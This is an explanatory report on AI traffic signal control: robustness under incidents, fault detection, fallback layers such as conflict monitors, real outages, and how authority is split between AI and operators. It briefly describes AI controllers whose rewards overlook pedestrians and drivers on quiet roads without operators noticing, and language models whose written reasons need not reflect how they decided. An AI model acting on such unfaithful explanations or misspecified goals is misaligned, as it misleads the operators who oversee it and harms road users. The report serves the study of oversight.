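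**Unfamiliar incidents.** In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) blocked lanes at random places in simulated networks. Drivers slowed down, changed lanes or took another route, so congestion could spread. The table gives average travel times in seconds for two of the five networks. For each learned method, it shows the best result during training.

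| Control | Cologne corridor: normal | With incidents | Ingolstadt region: normal | With incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 76 | 117 | 295 | 309 |
| Learned, each junction independent | 92 | 150 | 243 | 263 |
| Learned, based on queues before and after the junction | 111 | 179 | 285 | 307 |
| Learned, with managers for groups of junctions | 88 | 127 | 253 | 282 |

In the Cologne corridor, fixed-time control beat every learned method, with or without incidents, but in the Ingolstadt region all three learned methods in the table beat it. A method's good result in one town is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

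In a further test on an artificial grid, the independent controllers trained on normal traffic before incidents were introduced. Average travel time then rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. It fell as the controllers continued to learn, but remained erratic. On a real street, drivers would face these delays while the controllers learned.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether training on incidents helps. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that it did, and that without it travel times almost tripled in extreme cases. But Nguyen and colleagues found that controllers trained on normal traffic often coped better with incidents than controllers trained on incidents. Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 experiment used the same incident at the same junction in training and testing, while Nguyen and colleagues varied the place, time and severity. The incident-trained controllers in the later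 study may have learned the particular incidents they were trained on.

A simulation that uses real traffic counts can still leave out behaviour that matters. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses hourly counts from a junction in Kuwait, but its simulated drivers never run a red light or stop beyond the line, so the controller's training includes no cars stranded in the middle of the junction. Layout can also cause problems. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIGMA* that a controller whose inputs refer to north, south, east and west may treat an identical junction turned by 90 degrees as a new one.

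A controller can also work exactly as designed and still serve some people badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes several ways a reward can differ from what people want. The reward might give too little weight to one goal, for example by favoring short journeys over low emissions. It might also use a poor measure of the right goal, or measure the goal on only part of the road.

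The reward often omits pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reports that only 2 of 44 studies it reviewed considered other forms of transport, such as walking, in the reward. Drivers on quiet approaches can also wait longer. When Kwesiga and colleagues tested their more robust controller on unfamiliar traffic, two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated control. The reward counts total delay, so longer waits for a few drivers hardly affect it, and an operator monitoring the reward would see nothing wrong.

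### Why bad timing looks like heavy traffic

The camera at 5:09 shows a long queue on a main road in the evening peak, which operators expect there. They could recognise a fault only if they knew how long the queue would have been with better timing, which cameras cannot show.

A simple calculation shows how different causes can produce the same queue. The number of vehicles that can pass a signal is roughly

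capacity = flow during green × green time / cycle length

If two lanes release 3,600 vehicles per hour of green, a 45-second green in a 90-second cycle gives a capacity of 1,800 vehicles an hour. A 30-second green gives 1,200. The table compares this fault with two other invented cases.

| Cause | Vehicles arriving per hour | Vehicles crossing per hour | Green | Growth of queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
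| Heavy traffic | 2,100 | 1,800 | 45 s | 5 a minute |
| Green too short | 1,500 | 1,200 | 30 s | 5 a minute |
| Exit partly blocked | 1,500 | 1,200 | 45 s | 5 a minute |

An operator who sees only the queue can't tell these cases apart. A count of vehicles crossing the stop line rules out heavy traffic, and the length of the green separates the other two. But a short green isn't suspicious in itself, because an AI controller changes green times all day. The operator needs the queue, the count and the green time together, and the count may come from the detectors that have failed.

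Congestion also makes it harder to tell from a controller's decisions whether it is working properly. Kwesiga and colleagues note that when demand far exceeds capacity, learned and actuated signals both behave much like fixed-time ones, because most phases run to their maximum green. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the largest losses tended to occur on congested networks, so bad timing may do the most harm where a queue attracts the least attention.

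### Why most alarms can be false

Software could look for faults by comparing each junction with its usual performance. Suppose it checks 200 junctions every five minutes, day and night:

200 × 12 × 24 = 57,600 checks a day

If 0.1 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm, operators get about 57.6 false alarms a day. If two real faults occur and the software catches 90 per cent of such faults, operators also get an average of 1.8 true alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

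1.8 / (1.8 + 57.6) ≈ 3%

An alarm would arrive every 24 minutes on average, and operators would investigate 33 alarms for each real fault they found. At three minutes per alarm, they would spend about three hours a day investigating alarms. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
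| Original | 57.6 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Software catches every fault | 57.6 | 2 | 3.4% |
| False alarms on 0.01% of checks | 5.8 | 1.8 | 24% |
| One fault every ten days | 57.6 | 0.09 | 0.16% |

Operators can trust an alarm much more when there are fewer false alarms, but catching more faults makes little difference. In the last row, a more reliable AI controller causes fewer faults, which is good for drivers, but operators then get hundreds of false alarms for every real one. This makes the real faults easier to miss, because people miss rare targets most often.

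One remedy is to raise an alarm only after two bad checks in a row. If errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every 17 days, but the software would catch only 81 per cent of faults. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a football crowd that looks like a fault at 5:00 still looks like one at 5:05. The second check also adds five minutes, during which the queue may be growing.

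### Whether a language model's reasons help

Once operators suspect a fault, they have to find the cause, but most learned controllers give them a decision without an explanation. Language models can write out reasons, and *OracleTSC* (Jacob et al., 2026) presents this as a way to make signal control open to inspection.

A language model's reasons can be wrong about conditions on the street. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) tested language models that adjust an ordinary adaptive controller after an incident. In one example, maintenance closed a lane, so the controller should have given that lane a weight of zero. The model gave it 0.7 when asked only for an answer, and 0.5 when asked to reason step by step. It chose zero only when it also received reports of similar incidents.

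Wei and colleagues consider step-by-step reasoning essential for consistent logic, but their results are less clear. After a simulated crash in heavy traffic, adding a language model to one type of controller cut average delay from 306 to 263 seconds, whether or not the model reasoned step by step. Adding past reports cut it to 232 seconds. In some of the roadworks tests, delay was slightly longer with a model that reasoned step by step than with no language model. The experiment used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have overtaken, so current error rates may be lower.

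The reasons can also be wrong about how the model reached its decision. A language model generates its explanation as text, which can sound sensible without describing what determined the choice. Training doesn't necessarily correct this. Traffic-R1's training, for example, did not reward accurate explanations. Jacob and colleagues trained their model partly by making it more certain of the answer it had chosen. An operator who gets the same answer twice from such a model therefore learns little about whether the answer is right.

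It is still unclear whether operators catch more faults when they are given written reasons. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) prioritises testing whether explanations are faithful, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether operators rely on the model appropriately. It proposes small trials that compare language-model tools with existing screens and measure how many errors people detect, how long they take to correct them and how hard they have to work. A review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), finds support for using language models to explain situations and suggest strategies, but no evidence that they control signals better than specialised methods.

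Written reasons are most useful when they contain facts that an operator can check. If the controller at the city entrance reported "main road empty" beside a camera view of a full road, the operator could find the dead detectors in seconds. The report would only need to give the detector readings correctly, even if it didn't describe how the model decided. A plain display of those readings would work equally well. The danger is that an operator will read that the main road is quiet, accept this as a good reason for a short green and never open the camera view.

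*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) says that language models can also be too slow and inconsistent to switch signals directly. Its system therefore uses the model for advice and passes every final action through fixed signal rules.

### How well people run junctions by hand

Once the cause is found, somebody has to run the junction. The evidence that people can do this well comes mainly from studies of police officers at congested junctions. Pretty (1974), in *Police control of traffic*, observed a busy junction in Brisbane and found that the police performed about as well as signals. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) found that a police officer got more vehicles through congested junctions than actuated control did.

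The officers' main advantage was that they used long cycles. Every change of phase wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and the next starts moving. If a cycle of C seconds includes L wasted seconds, the usable share is

1 − L / C

With four phases that each waste 4 seconds, L is 16 seconds. A 60-second cycle then leaves 73 per cent of the time for moving traffic, a 120-second cycle 87 per cent, and a 180-second cycle 91 per cent. The gains shrink as cycles get longer, and Mahalel and colleagues also found that vehicles cross more slowly late in a long green. Longer cycles also mean longer waits for people on foot and on side roads. The researchers argued that automatic signals could use the same strategy, so the result doesn't show that a person is needed.

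Officers' decisions seem fairly predictable. For *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies*, Parr and Wolshon (2015) filmed police directing traffic at events in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Miami Gardens, Florida. In both places, officers tended to extend the green for the busiest directions and avoid long gaps in the flow. The researchers built a statistical model of this behaviour that estimated an officer's choice second by second, and used it to control signals in a simulation. Software may therefore be able to copy an officer's usual choices, but it would have more trouble detecting what the officer can see, such as a lorry blocking the exit.

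Practice affects how well people control traffic signals by hand. In *Evaluation of manual traffic-signal control under oversaturated conditions* (2013), people operated a simulated junction using controls like those in a roadside cabinet. Manual control and two computer-optimised plans all performed better than the normal timing plan from Charlottesville, Virginia. Manual control produced the least delay, but its advantage over the optimised plans was not statistically significant across all attempts. It was significant when the researchers analysed only the operators' third and fourth attempts.

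An operator who takes over from an AI controller once a year is more like someone doing it for the first time, even before allowing for skills lost through disuse. The operator also sees the junction through a camera, if there is one, and may have other junctions to deal with. Sending a police officer would give a better view, but Wei and colleagues describe this as slow and labour-intensive.

Control-room staff can also change a signal's program instead of choosing every green by hand. *Real time intervention in traffic signals* (Sermpis and Kefallinos, 2010) describes such changes at the Athens Traffic Management Centre, some prepared in advance and some made live. At the junction in the example, one such change is enough because the old 45-second green was adequate. If a crash had blocked the main road, the operator would have had to work out a new timing under pressure.

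These studies show that trained people on site can match or beat ordinary signals in heavy traffic, but taking over a junction with a long queue and an unknown fault is much harder.

### Why a late response costs so much

The queue at the city entrance grows throughout the 14 minutes before the operator restores the longer green. Vehicles arrive at 1,500 an hour, or 25 a minute. The fault cuts capacity from 1,800 to 1,200 an hour, so only 20 a minute can leave. The queue grows by 5 vehicles a minute and contains 5T vehicles after T minutes.

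When the operator restores the full capacity of 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by 5 a minute, so it needs another T minutes to clear. On a graph of queue length against time, this makes a triangle with a base of 2T and a height of 5T. Its area is the total delay:

delay = ½ × 2T × 5T = 5T² vehicle-minutes

| Response time | Longest queue | Time until queue clears | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
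| 1 minute | 5 vehicles | 2 minutes | 5 vehicle-minutes |
| 7 minutes | 35 vehicles | 14 minutes | 245 vehicle-minutes |
| 14 minutes | 70 vehicles | 28 minutes | 980 vehicle-minutes |

A response that takes 14 times as long causes 196 times as much delay, because more vehicles get caught and the queue takes longer to clear. A minute saved at any stage, such as noticing the fault or finding its cause, reduces the delay by the same amount.

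The formula also gives the extra delay caused by confirming alarms. If software alerts the operator after 2 minutes instead of 9, the response time falls from 14 minutes to 7 and the delay falls by three-quarters. If the software waits 5 minutes for a second bad check before alerting the operator, the response takes 12 minutes and the delay rises to 720 vehicle-minutes, almost three times the delay with an immediate alarm.

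The result depends strongly on how much spare capacity the junction normally has. If a queue grows by g vehicles a minute during the fault and shrinks by r a minute afterwards, then

delay = ½ × g × T² × (1 + g / r)

If 1,700 vehicles arrive an hour instead of 1,500, g is 8.3 and r is 1.7, so the delay becomes 25T². A 13 per cent increase in traffic therefore makes the same fault cause five times as much delay. After a 14-minute response, the queue takes another 70 minutes to clear.

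### When the queue reaches the next junction

These figures assume that the queue has room to grow. With 1,500 vehicles an hour arriving and 7 metres of road per vehicle, a queue that fills a single lane lengthens by 35 metres a minute. It reaches a junction 300 metres upstream in

300 / 35 ≈ 8.6 minutes

If drivers spread evenly over two lanes, it takes about 17 minutes. In the single-lane case, the queue blocks the upstream junction just before the operator notices it at 5:09. From then on, the formula underestimates the delay, because the queue also holds up drivers on the crossing road who would not have passed the faulty signal.

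Diagnosis also gets harder, because the upstream junction may now raise its own alarm although its controller and detectors are working. An operator who lengthens the green towards the city there sends more cars into a road that is already full. The operator has to find the downstream end of the queue, restore the flow there and let space open up backwards through the network.

Researchers have begun to train signals for this kind of recovery. HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026) describes a controller whose reward depends on the total gap between a disrupted network's performance and its normal level. This total is the same kind of area as the triangle in the queue example, so training favors limiting both the depth and the length of a disruption.

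The team tested it on simulated versions of the road networks in Sioux Falls and Anaheim, after cutting the capacity of some roads by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In one severe case in Sioux Falls, the network settled after 38 rounds in which simulated travellers changed their routes and departure times, compared with 49 to 70 rounds under three conventional methods. In another severe case, the accumulated loss was about 18 per cent higher with a reward based on total travel cost than with the recovery reward.

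The rounds are steps in a model and do not correspond to days. The controller also received the flow and capacity of each road, so the tests are more relevant to a crash or a flood than to a fault in the controller's own detectors. At the city entrance, such a controller could have the right goal and still shorten the main road's green, because its detectors report empty lanes. The operator faces the same problem at 5:28. If they return the junction to AI control as soon as the queue clears, before anyone has repaired the detectors, the fault starts again.

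## Fallbacks that work without a person

The short green at the city entrance delayed drivers for 14 minutes before an operator corrected it. If the junction had shown green to two crossing roads, cars could have collided within seconds, long before an operator noticed. Engineers guard against faults that cause harm this quickly with simpler layers of control underneath the main one. These layers are older than AI traffic controllers and work the same way whether a learned system or a clock times the green lights.

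### How a conflict monitor works

A conflict monitor is a separate device at the junction that overrides the signal controller when it detects an unsafe condition, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a regional council's primer. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps. Each of its channels covers the lights for one movement, such as a left turn or a pedestrian crossing.
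2. It compares the channels with a table in which engineers have marked the pairs that may go at the same time. A junction with eight vehicle movements and four pedestrian ones has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.
3. It trips if two conflicting channels both carry a "go" signal, or if a channel has no voltage on any of its lights. American monitors typically trip within about half a second, during which a car at 40 mph travels 9 metres.
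4. It takes the lamps away from the controller and makes every signal flash.

The signal monitor checks the wires to the lamps rather than the controller's commands, so it can catch faults from several sources. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual* lists malfunctioning controllers, faulty load switches (which power the lamps) and miswiring. A missing light counts as a fault because drivers who see no signal may drive into crossing traffic that has a green.

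A traffic signal must be able to flash even when its controller fails. *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, from the US federal manual, therefore requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a manual switch that can start it. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* says the flash after a malfunction should be red in every direction.

The junction keeps flashing until a technician can fix the fault, according to the *Knowledge Base* of Jefferson County, Colorado. An automatic reset would be risky because a loose wire can make contact for a minute and then fail again. Under a City of Toronto maintenance procedure (2017), the technician reads the monitor's fault display, works out which lights are involved, repairs the fault and records it in a logbook. With the signals on manual flash, the technician resets the monitor and moves the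 controller to the main road's amber. The signals return to automatic control only when vehicle and pedestrian traffic permits.

### What flashing and dark signals cost

American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, and they are also supposed to stop at a dark signal. After an impaired driver hit a control box in Lakewood, Washington, in July 2026, KIRO 7 told drivers to treat blacked-out junctions as four-way stops unless barricades blocked them (*DUI driver hits Lakewood traffic control box, knocking out traffic signals nearby*, 2026). In October, Californian officials urged extra caution at dark signals during a planned safety shutoff (Alley, *Drivers Reminded to Stop at Dark Traffic Signals During Power Outages*, 2026). In November, *Intersection Lights Flashing* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a state highways crew had directed traffic by hand at a malfunctioning junction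 in Elkins, West Virginia.

Taking turns prevents most collisions but moves far fewer cars. Suppose the junction at the city entrance goes to flashing red. Its four approaches take turns, and two cars side by side enter every two seconds. Each approach then gets a turn every eight seconds, so the main road's capacity is

2 × 3,600 / 8 = 900 vehicles an hour

compared with 1,800 under normal signals. With 1,500 vehicles arriving an hour, the queue grows by 10 a minute, twice as fast as it did under the AI controller's short green. If the technician takes an hour to restore the signals, 600 vehicles are waiting, and they need another two hours to clear.

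These numbers are invented, and in practice some drivers would find another route. But they show why a system shouldn't respond to every fault by flashing. Preventing conflicting greens justifies a long queue because they can kill, but flashing could be worse than a badly timed green.

### Times that the software must not shorten

The next layer is a set of minimum times enforced by the local controller. When an AI traffic controller requests a green on another road, the local controller first finishes the current minimum green. It then runs the full amber and all-red, which take about five seconds in total on a 40 mph road, regardless of how urgent the request is.

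This works only if the AI controller can choose between greens but can't edit the stored times. If an installer lets it edit them, a software error could produce a one-second amber. A monitor that checks only for conflicts and missing voltage would not detect this, because two roads would never have a green at the same time.

Minimum times also don't stop a controller from switching too often. If it gives each road only 10 seconds of green, followed by 5 seconds of amber and all-red, the junction spends a third of its time changing over. A minimum also protects only the people its designers planned for. Wei and colleagues simulated a minimum green of 30 seconds, based on pedestrians who walk at 1.3 metres a second. Those pedestrians cover 39 metres in that time, but the simulation's elderly pedestrians, who walk at 0.7 metres a second, cover only 21.

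### When the central computer fails

When a junction loses its link to the central system, the controller in its own cabinet still switches the lights, so they don't have to go dark or flash. If that controller has a clock and a stored timetable, it can change to the morning plan at the right time without instructions. Neighbouring junctions can stay coordinated if their clocks agree. But if one clock is 20 seconds fast, 44 per cent of the cars that should have caught a 45-second green arrive after it has ended.

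When Montgomery County, Maryland, lost its central traffic computer in 2009, its signals had no good local timetable to fall back on. The computer, with parts more than 25 years old, crashed just before midnight on 3 November. Staff restarted it, but it had crashed again by 3 a.m., according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area* reported that some 750 signals then failed to go into rush-hour mode. They stayed on the timings for quiet roads. Floreen (2009), a county council member, complained in *What's the Story with the Lights?* that few people had avoided "the mess created by off-peak signal timing".

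The county finished reconnecting the signals at 11 p.m. on 5 November, about 44 hours after the second crash. In the meantime, crews adjusted about 200 signals by hand, using reports from bus drivers and a traffic-spotting aeroplane, and the county offered free bus rides. To find the fault, staff tracked down a retired contractor and talked him through their checks.

County officials said the failure was not a safety issue because the lights had stayed on. That is reasonable if the concern is conflicting greens, but long queues can also cause crashes and delay ambulances. The fallback's main weakness was that it kept whatever plan was running when the computer failed. If the computer had failed at 8 a.m., drivers would probably have had much shorter delays that morning but longer ones at night.

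Within about a month of the 2009 crash, Montgomery County crews had installed about 35 battery backups, along with equipment at 200 junctions so that the signals there could keep to time without the central computer. The central system failed again the next year, and the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* (2010) reported that the county was three years into a $35 million project to let every signal run without it. The Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* reported that replacing the computer took nearly three years from the crash, partly because engineers had to lay new cables while keeping the old ones working.

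An AI traffic controller that runs on a central server creates the same dependence. If its link fails at 3 a.m. and the junctions keep the last settings it sent, they will still be running night timings at 8 a.m.

### Harm without a conflict

Each layer covers a narrow set of faults.

| Layer | What it prevents | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitor | Conflicting greens; a movement with no lights | Bad timing; a signal head turned towards the wrong road |
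| Minimum green, amber and all-red | Changes too quick for drivers or pedestrians | Greens that are too long, or that come too rarely |
| Maximum green | One road holding the green for ever while others wait | A fair-looking split that is wrong for the traffic |
| Local timetable | Loss of control when the central link fails | A crash, a closed road or an unusual crowd |
| Flashing signals | Conflicting greens while the controller is out of use | Long queues; drivers who don't stop |

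Jefferson County notes that crashes and strong winds occasionally rotate signal heads, as in the first row, so that drivers on the wrong road can see the lights. The monitor can't detect this hazard because the voltages are all correct.

An AI traffic controller can also do serious harm while obeying every rule in the table. Suppose a one-lane motorway exit is 300 metres long and holds about 43 cars. If 12 cars arrive each minute and the signal at the end releases 8, the lane fills in about 11 minutes. The queue then reaches the motorway, where drivers may come upon it at 70 mph. Without breaking a rule, a controller could also give a side road such short green lights that its queue never clears, or trap an ambulance behind cars that have nowhere to go.

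Engineers can write extra rules for these cases. A detector near the top of the exit can force a longer green, a limit on waiting time can ensure the side road gets a green, and a transmitter in the ambulance can request priority. But a rule that relies on a dead detector never takes effect. Two rules can also call for a green on conflicting roads at once, so engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes precedence.

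### England's motorway signs

On England's smart motorways, operators use overhead signs to lower speed limits and close lanes. A red X over a lane means drivers must leave it. On "all-lane-running" stretches, the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down may have to stop in moving traffic. National Highways, the company in charge, explains in *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* that one traffic management system sets the signs, detects stopped vehicles and shows the camera pictures. A single failure can therefore remove several protections.

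On 26 October 2022, operators on most of the smart motorway network could not close lanes between 5.45 p.m. and 9.30 p.m. National Highways had planned to switch the system off for two hours, but unexpected faults appeared when staff restarted it, according to the BBC's *Smart motorways*. The Independent's *National Highways apologise after 'unexpected issues' with smart motorways* quotes a campaigner who said insiders had seen random messages appear on signs. National Highways did not confirm this in the quoted apology.

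An unplanned failure followed at about 8.30 a.m. on 22 February 2023 and lasted around two hours. Operators could not set message signs or clear red Xs already showing, according to Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage*. The cameras kept working. National Highways reportedly sent traffic officers to the most dangerous places, according to Highways Magazine's *National Highways urgently investigates smart motorway tech crashes*. The company said it did not believe anyone had been hurt.

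A motorway sign has no obvious safe state to fall back to. If it freezes with a red X, it keeps protecting a stranded car but also keeps the lane closed after the car has gone. Drivers who see this may take the next red X less seriously. If it freezes blank, it can't warn drivers about a car that breaks down later. A very low speed limit on every sign would reduce the danger from a stranded car but could create queues over a large area.

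Smart motorways continue to have outages. The *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, records 304 in 2024, including 266 on all-lane-running stretches. The median outage on those stretches lasted about four hours, but the mean was almost 13 because a few lasted for days. Many affected only a handful of devices, and some affected none.

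The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) records 306 outages in 2025. On 2 April, a fault lasting three and a half hours disabled every camera on the national network except those in two tunnels, and then every emergency roadside telephone. In June, a power failure on the M25 disabled the radars, signs and cameras on about 1.3 km of road for more than 33 hours. In both cases, National Highways lowered speeds and sent out patrols.

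Patrols are a slow substitute for the radars that detect stopped vehicles. In 2024 tests, the radars detected 86 per cent of stopped vehicles, in 12.9 seconds on average. Traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 43 seconds to reach stopped vehicles on all-lane-running stretches, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, which covers the year to March 2026. If 20 vehicles a minute are using the lane, about 170 have to brake or steer around the stranded car before an officer arrives. The officers' average comes mostly from days when the technology was working, so they could take longer in an outage.

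The people who provide the fallback also need to know that it has started. The BBC's *Claims that smart motorways tech leaves drivers at risk* quotes a traffic officer who said that staff sometimes switch off the radar for repairs, and added, "I don't always know it's off."

### The Iberian power cut

Spain and Portugal lost power at about 12.30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Traffic signals went dark, and cars crawled or stopped while police tried to direct them, according to AFP's *Massive blackout hits all of Spain and Portugal* (2025). RTÉ's *No power, no phone, no transport* (2025) describes sirens, whistles and car horns as police tried to keep traffic moving at Cibeles Square, one of Madrid's busiest junctions.

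Police could not cover every junction. In Catalonia they took charge of the major ones, and Ara reported that drivers elsewhere were generally sensible and cautious. Spain's traffic directorate urged people not to drive, according to Atalayar's *An unprecedented blackout paralyses Spain and Portugal and affects south-west France*. But mobile and internet networks had failed over large areas, so many drivers may not have received the advice.

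The city of Málaga activated its emergency plan at 1.10 p.m. All 469 of its signalled junctions were working the next day, according to Ayuntamiento de Málaga's *Información sobre la respuesta del Ayuntamiento a la crisis* (2025). Spain had restored more than 99 per cent of its electricity supply by 6 a.m. on 29 April, DW (2025) reported.

The table compares the fallbacks in these cases. None of the accounts measures how much road capacity was lost, so the capacity column gives only the likely effect.

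| Failure | Did the fallback protect people? | Likely effect on capacity | Had staff practised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, 2009 | Yes, against conflicting greens | Large loss in rush hours | No drill reported; much of the response looks improvised |
| England, October 2022 | Only through patrols | Small, unless a vehicle broke down | No drill reported |
| England, February 2023 | Partly; existing lane closures stayed | Some lanes closed longer than necessary | The company cited "well-rehearsed procedures" |
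| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Only through police and careful drivers | Very large loss in big cities | Málaga had an emergency plan; no drill reported |

The English regulator found that National Highways had a well-documented set of measures for outages but could not systematically measure how outages affected road users. Without that information, it is hard to know whether the procedures work in practice, however often staff rehearse them.

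### Why a road network can't pull over

A Level 3 car whose driver ignores a takeover request can stop and wait for help. A junction could do the equivalent by showing red in every direction, but this is safe for only a few minutes. At the city entrance, 25 vehicles a minute would keep arriving. In two lanes, with 7 metres per vehicle, their queue would grow by 87.5 metres a minute and block a junction 300 metres upstream in about three and a half minutes.

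A fallback for a road network has to keep traffic moving, and it works best in stages. If the AI traffic controller fails, the junction can change to actuated control, and if the detectors fail too, to a fixed plan for the time of day. Flashing signals are for faults that make normal signals unsafe. Dark signals are the last resort because they leave drivers and automated cars to manage the junction themselves. In San Francisco in December 2025, automated cars stopped at dark signals to ask remote staff for confirmation.

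The stages can fail together. A power cut disables the AI controller, the local controller, the flasher and possibly the network that would have carried the alert to operators. Batteries at the most important junctions can prevent this for a few hours, so the police can concentrate on the other junctions.

### Keeping a conventional controller in charge

The fallback can be simpler if the conventional controller keeps running and AI adjusts only a few of its settings. Wei and colleagues designed their "virtual traffic police" this way. They argue that this design avoids the cost of replacing existing equipment, and that a language model in direct control could give a green light to a blocked road.

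In one version, the conventional controller gives each possible green a score:

score = sum over its movements of (weight × pressure)

Pressure can be the queue before the junction minus the queue after it, and the weight reflects how many vehicles the lane can release. The controller chooses the green with the highest score. After an incident, the language model changes the weights, but the controller still chooses the greens.

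Suppose the east–west road has a pressure of 20 and the north–south road 12. With both weights at 1, the east–west road gets the green. If a crash has blocked that road completely, its cars can't use the green, so the model should set its weight to 0. The north–south road then gets the green, by 12 to 0. But if the model sets the weight to 0.7, the controller works correctly and still gives the blocked road the green, by 14 to 12. As with the safety guards near Nashville, restricting what the AI can do limits the harm from a mistake without preventing it.

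In simulation, the design did well on incidents for which it had no past reports. In heavy traffic, this type of controller cut the average delay of ambulances at the junction from 97.6 seconds to zero. In another test, 84 per cent of elderly pedestrians finished crossing during the green the first time the system handled the situation, and 99 per cent did the second time. The improvement came from also using the language model as a "verifier" that assesses each decision and stores the assessment for later.

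In the published algorithm, however, the controller receives the new weights whether the verifier's verdict is good or bad, so an error can affect the first pedestrian before the verdict helps later ones. A road authority could instead keep the old weights unless the verdict is good. That would be safer only if the verifier catches the model's errors, which is uncertain when both are language models. The experiment also covered only one junction, in hour-long simulations.

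Keeping the conventional controller in charge means the fallback is in use all day, so engineers notice when its detectors or timings need attention. A separate backup plan may go unused for years while traffic patterns change. The simulation didn't test this practical advantage.

The design could still repeat Montgomery County's mistake. The algorithm keeps each set of weights in force until the language model provides another. If the model sets a lane's weight to zero after a crash and then loses its connection, the weight stays at zero after the road has reopened, and drivers in that lane may wait a long time for a green light. A time limit would prevent this. The controller would return to the normal weights unless the model renewed its own every few minutes.

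## How authority can be divided, and what the law requires

When AI adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, two machines share authority. A traffic management centre also has to divide authority between the machines and the operator. The four main ways to do this differ most in what happens when the operator is busy or looking elsewhere.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Main risk |
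|---|---|---|
| The operator approves every action | Nothing changes | Approvals pile up or become a formality |
| The operator holds a veto | The AI's action goes ahead | The veto expires before the operator has looked |
| The operator runs some junctions and the AI runs the rest | The AI's junctions adapt; the operator's keep their last settings | Trouble where the two areas meet |
| Authority shifts with workload | The AI may take on more work | The operator loses track of who controls what |

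Most tests of these arrangements come from air traffic control, where a controller's main job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. In this field, a conflict means two aircraft are on course to get too close.

### Approving every action

The European project MAHALO tested human approval of software proposals with air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part. The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, software handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. Controllers could accept or change the proposal, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

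The proposals came in three styles: one imitated the controller's own habits, one imitated the whole group's, and one was a calculated optimum. The personal style did not consistently do better. In one Italian scenario controllers agreed most with the optimum, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least. Most controllers had varied their solutions when they met the same conflict again, so they had no fixed style for the software to imitate.

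In an experiment by Westin and colleagues, explanations did not make air traffic controllers more willing to accept advice overall, and sometimes seemed to make them less willing. The explanations showed how far apart the software meant to keep the aircraft, so a controller who preferred a different distance could see the mismatch. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, which may mean they accept less of it. A high approval rate would therefore be the wrong measure of success for a road authority. The experiment did not measure whether controllers would catch dangerous advice.

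Air traffic controllers were reluctant to accept proposals without inspecting them first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project. Requiring approval is meant to ensure this inspection. But *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), an article from Delft University of Technology and the air traffic centre in Maastricht, argues that checking a computer's solution can take as long as working one out.

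Suppose 200 AI-run junctions each propose a change every 15 minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check one:

200 × 4 × 20 = 16,000 seconds of checking per hour

That is about 4.4 hours of work every hour, so the centre would need five operators who did nothing else. Approval suits changes that are rare or can wait, such as the next day's signal plans in the Traffic-R1 trial.

### Holding a veto

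A veto takes less of the operator's time than a consent requirement because silence counts as agreement. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) proposes allowing a veto in some cases but requiring consent before software redirects any aircraft that the controller is directing personally. A road authority could adopt the same rule, so that the AI could change its own junctions subject to a veto but would need consent to change one that an operator had taken over.

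The length of the veto period matters. A design from CODA, another European air traffic project, originally gave controllers five seconds to veto. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two expert controllers who reviewed the final prototype found this much too short. One comment was "10 is better, 15 even better". The reviewers also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the software started it.

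Those are two people's opinions, but a simple calculation supports them. Suppose an operator looks at the list of pending actions once a minute and needs 5 seconds to judge each one. If the veto period lasts w seconds, the share of actions that the operator can judge in time is

(w − 5) / 60

| Veto period | Share judged in time |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 0% |
| 15 s | 17% |
| 30 s | 42% |
| 65 s | 100% |

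A sound for each action would bring the operator's eyes to the list sooner, but with hundreds of junctions it would sound almost constantly.

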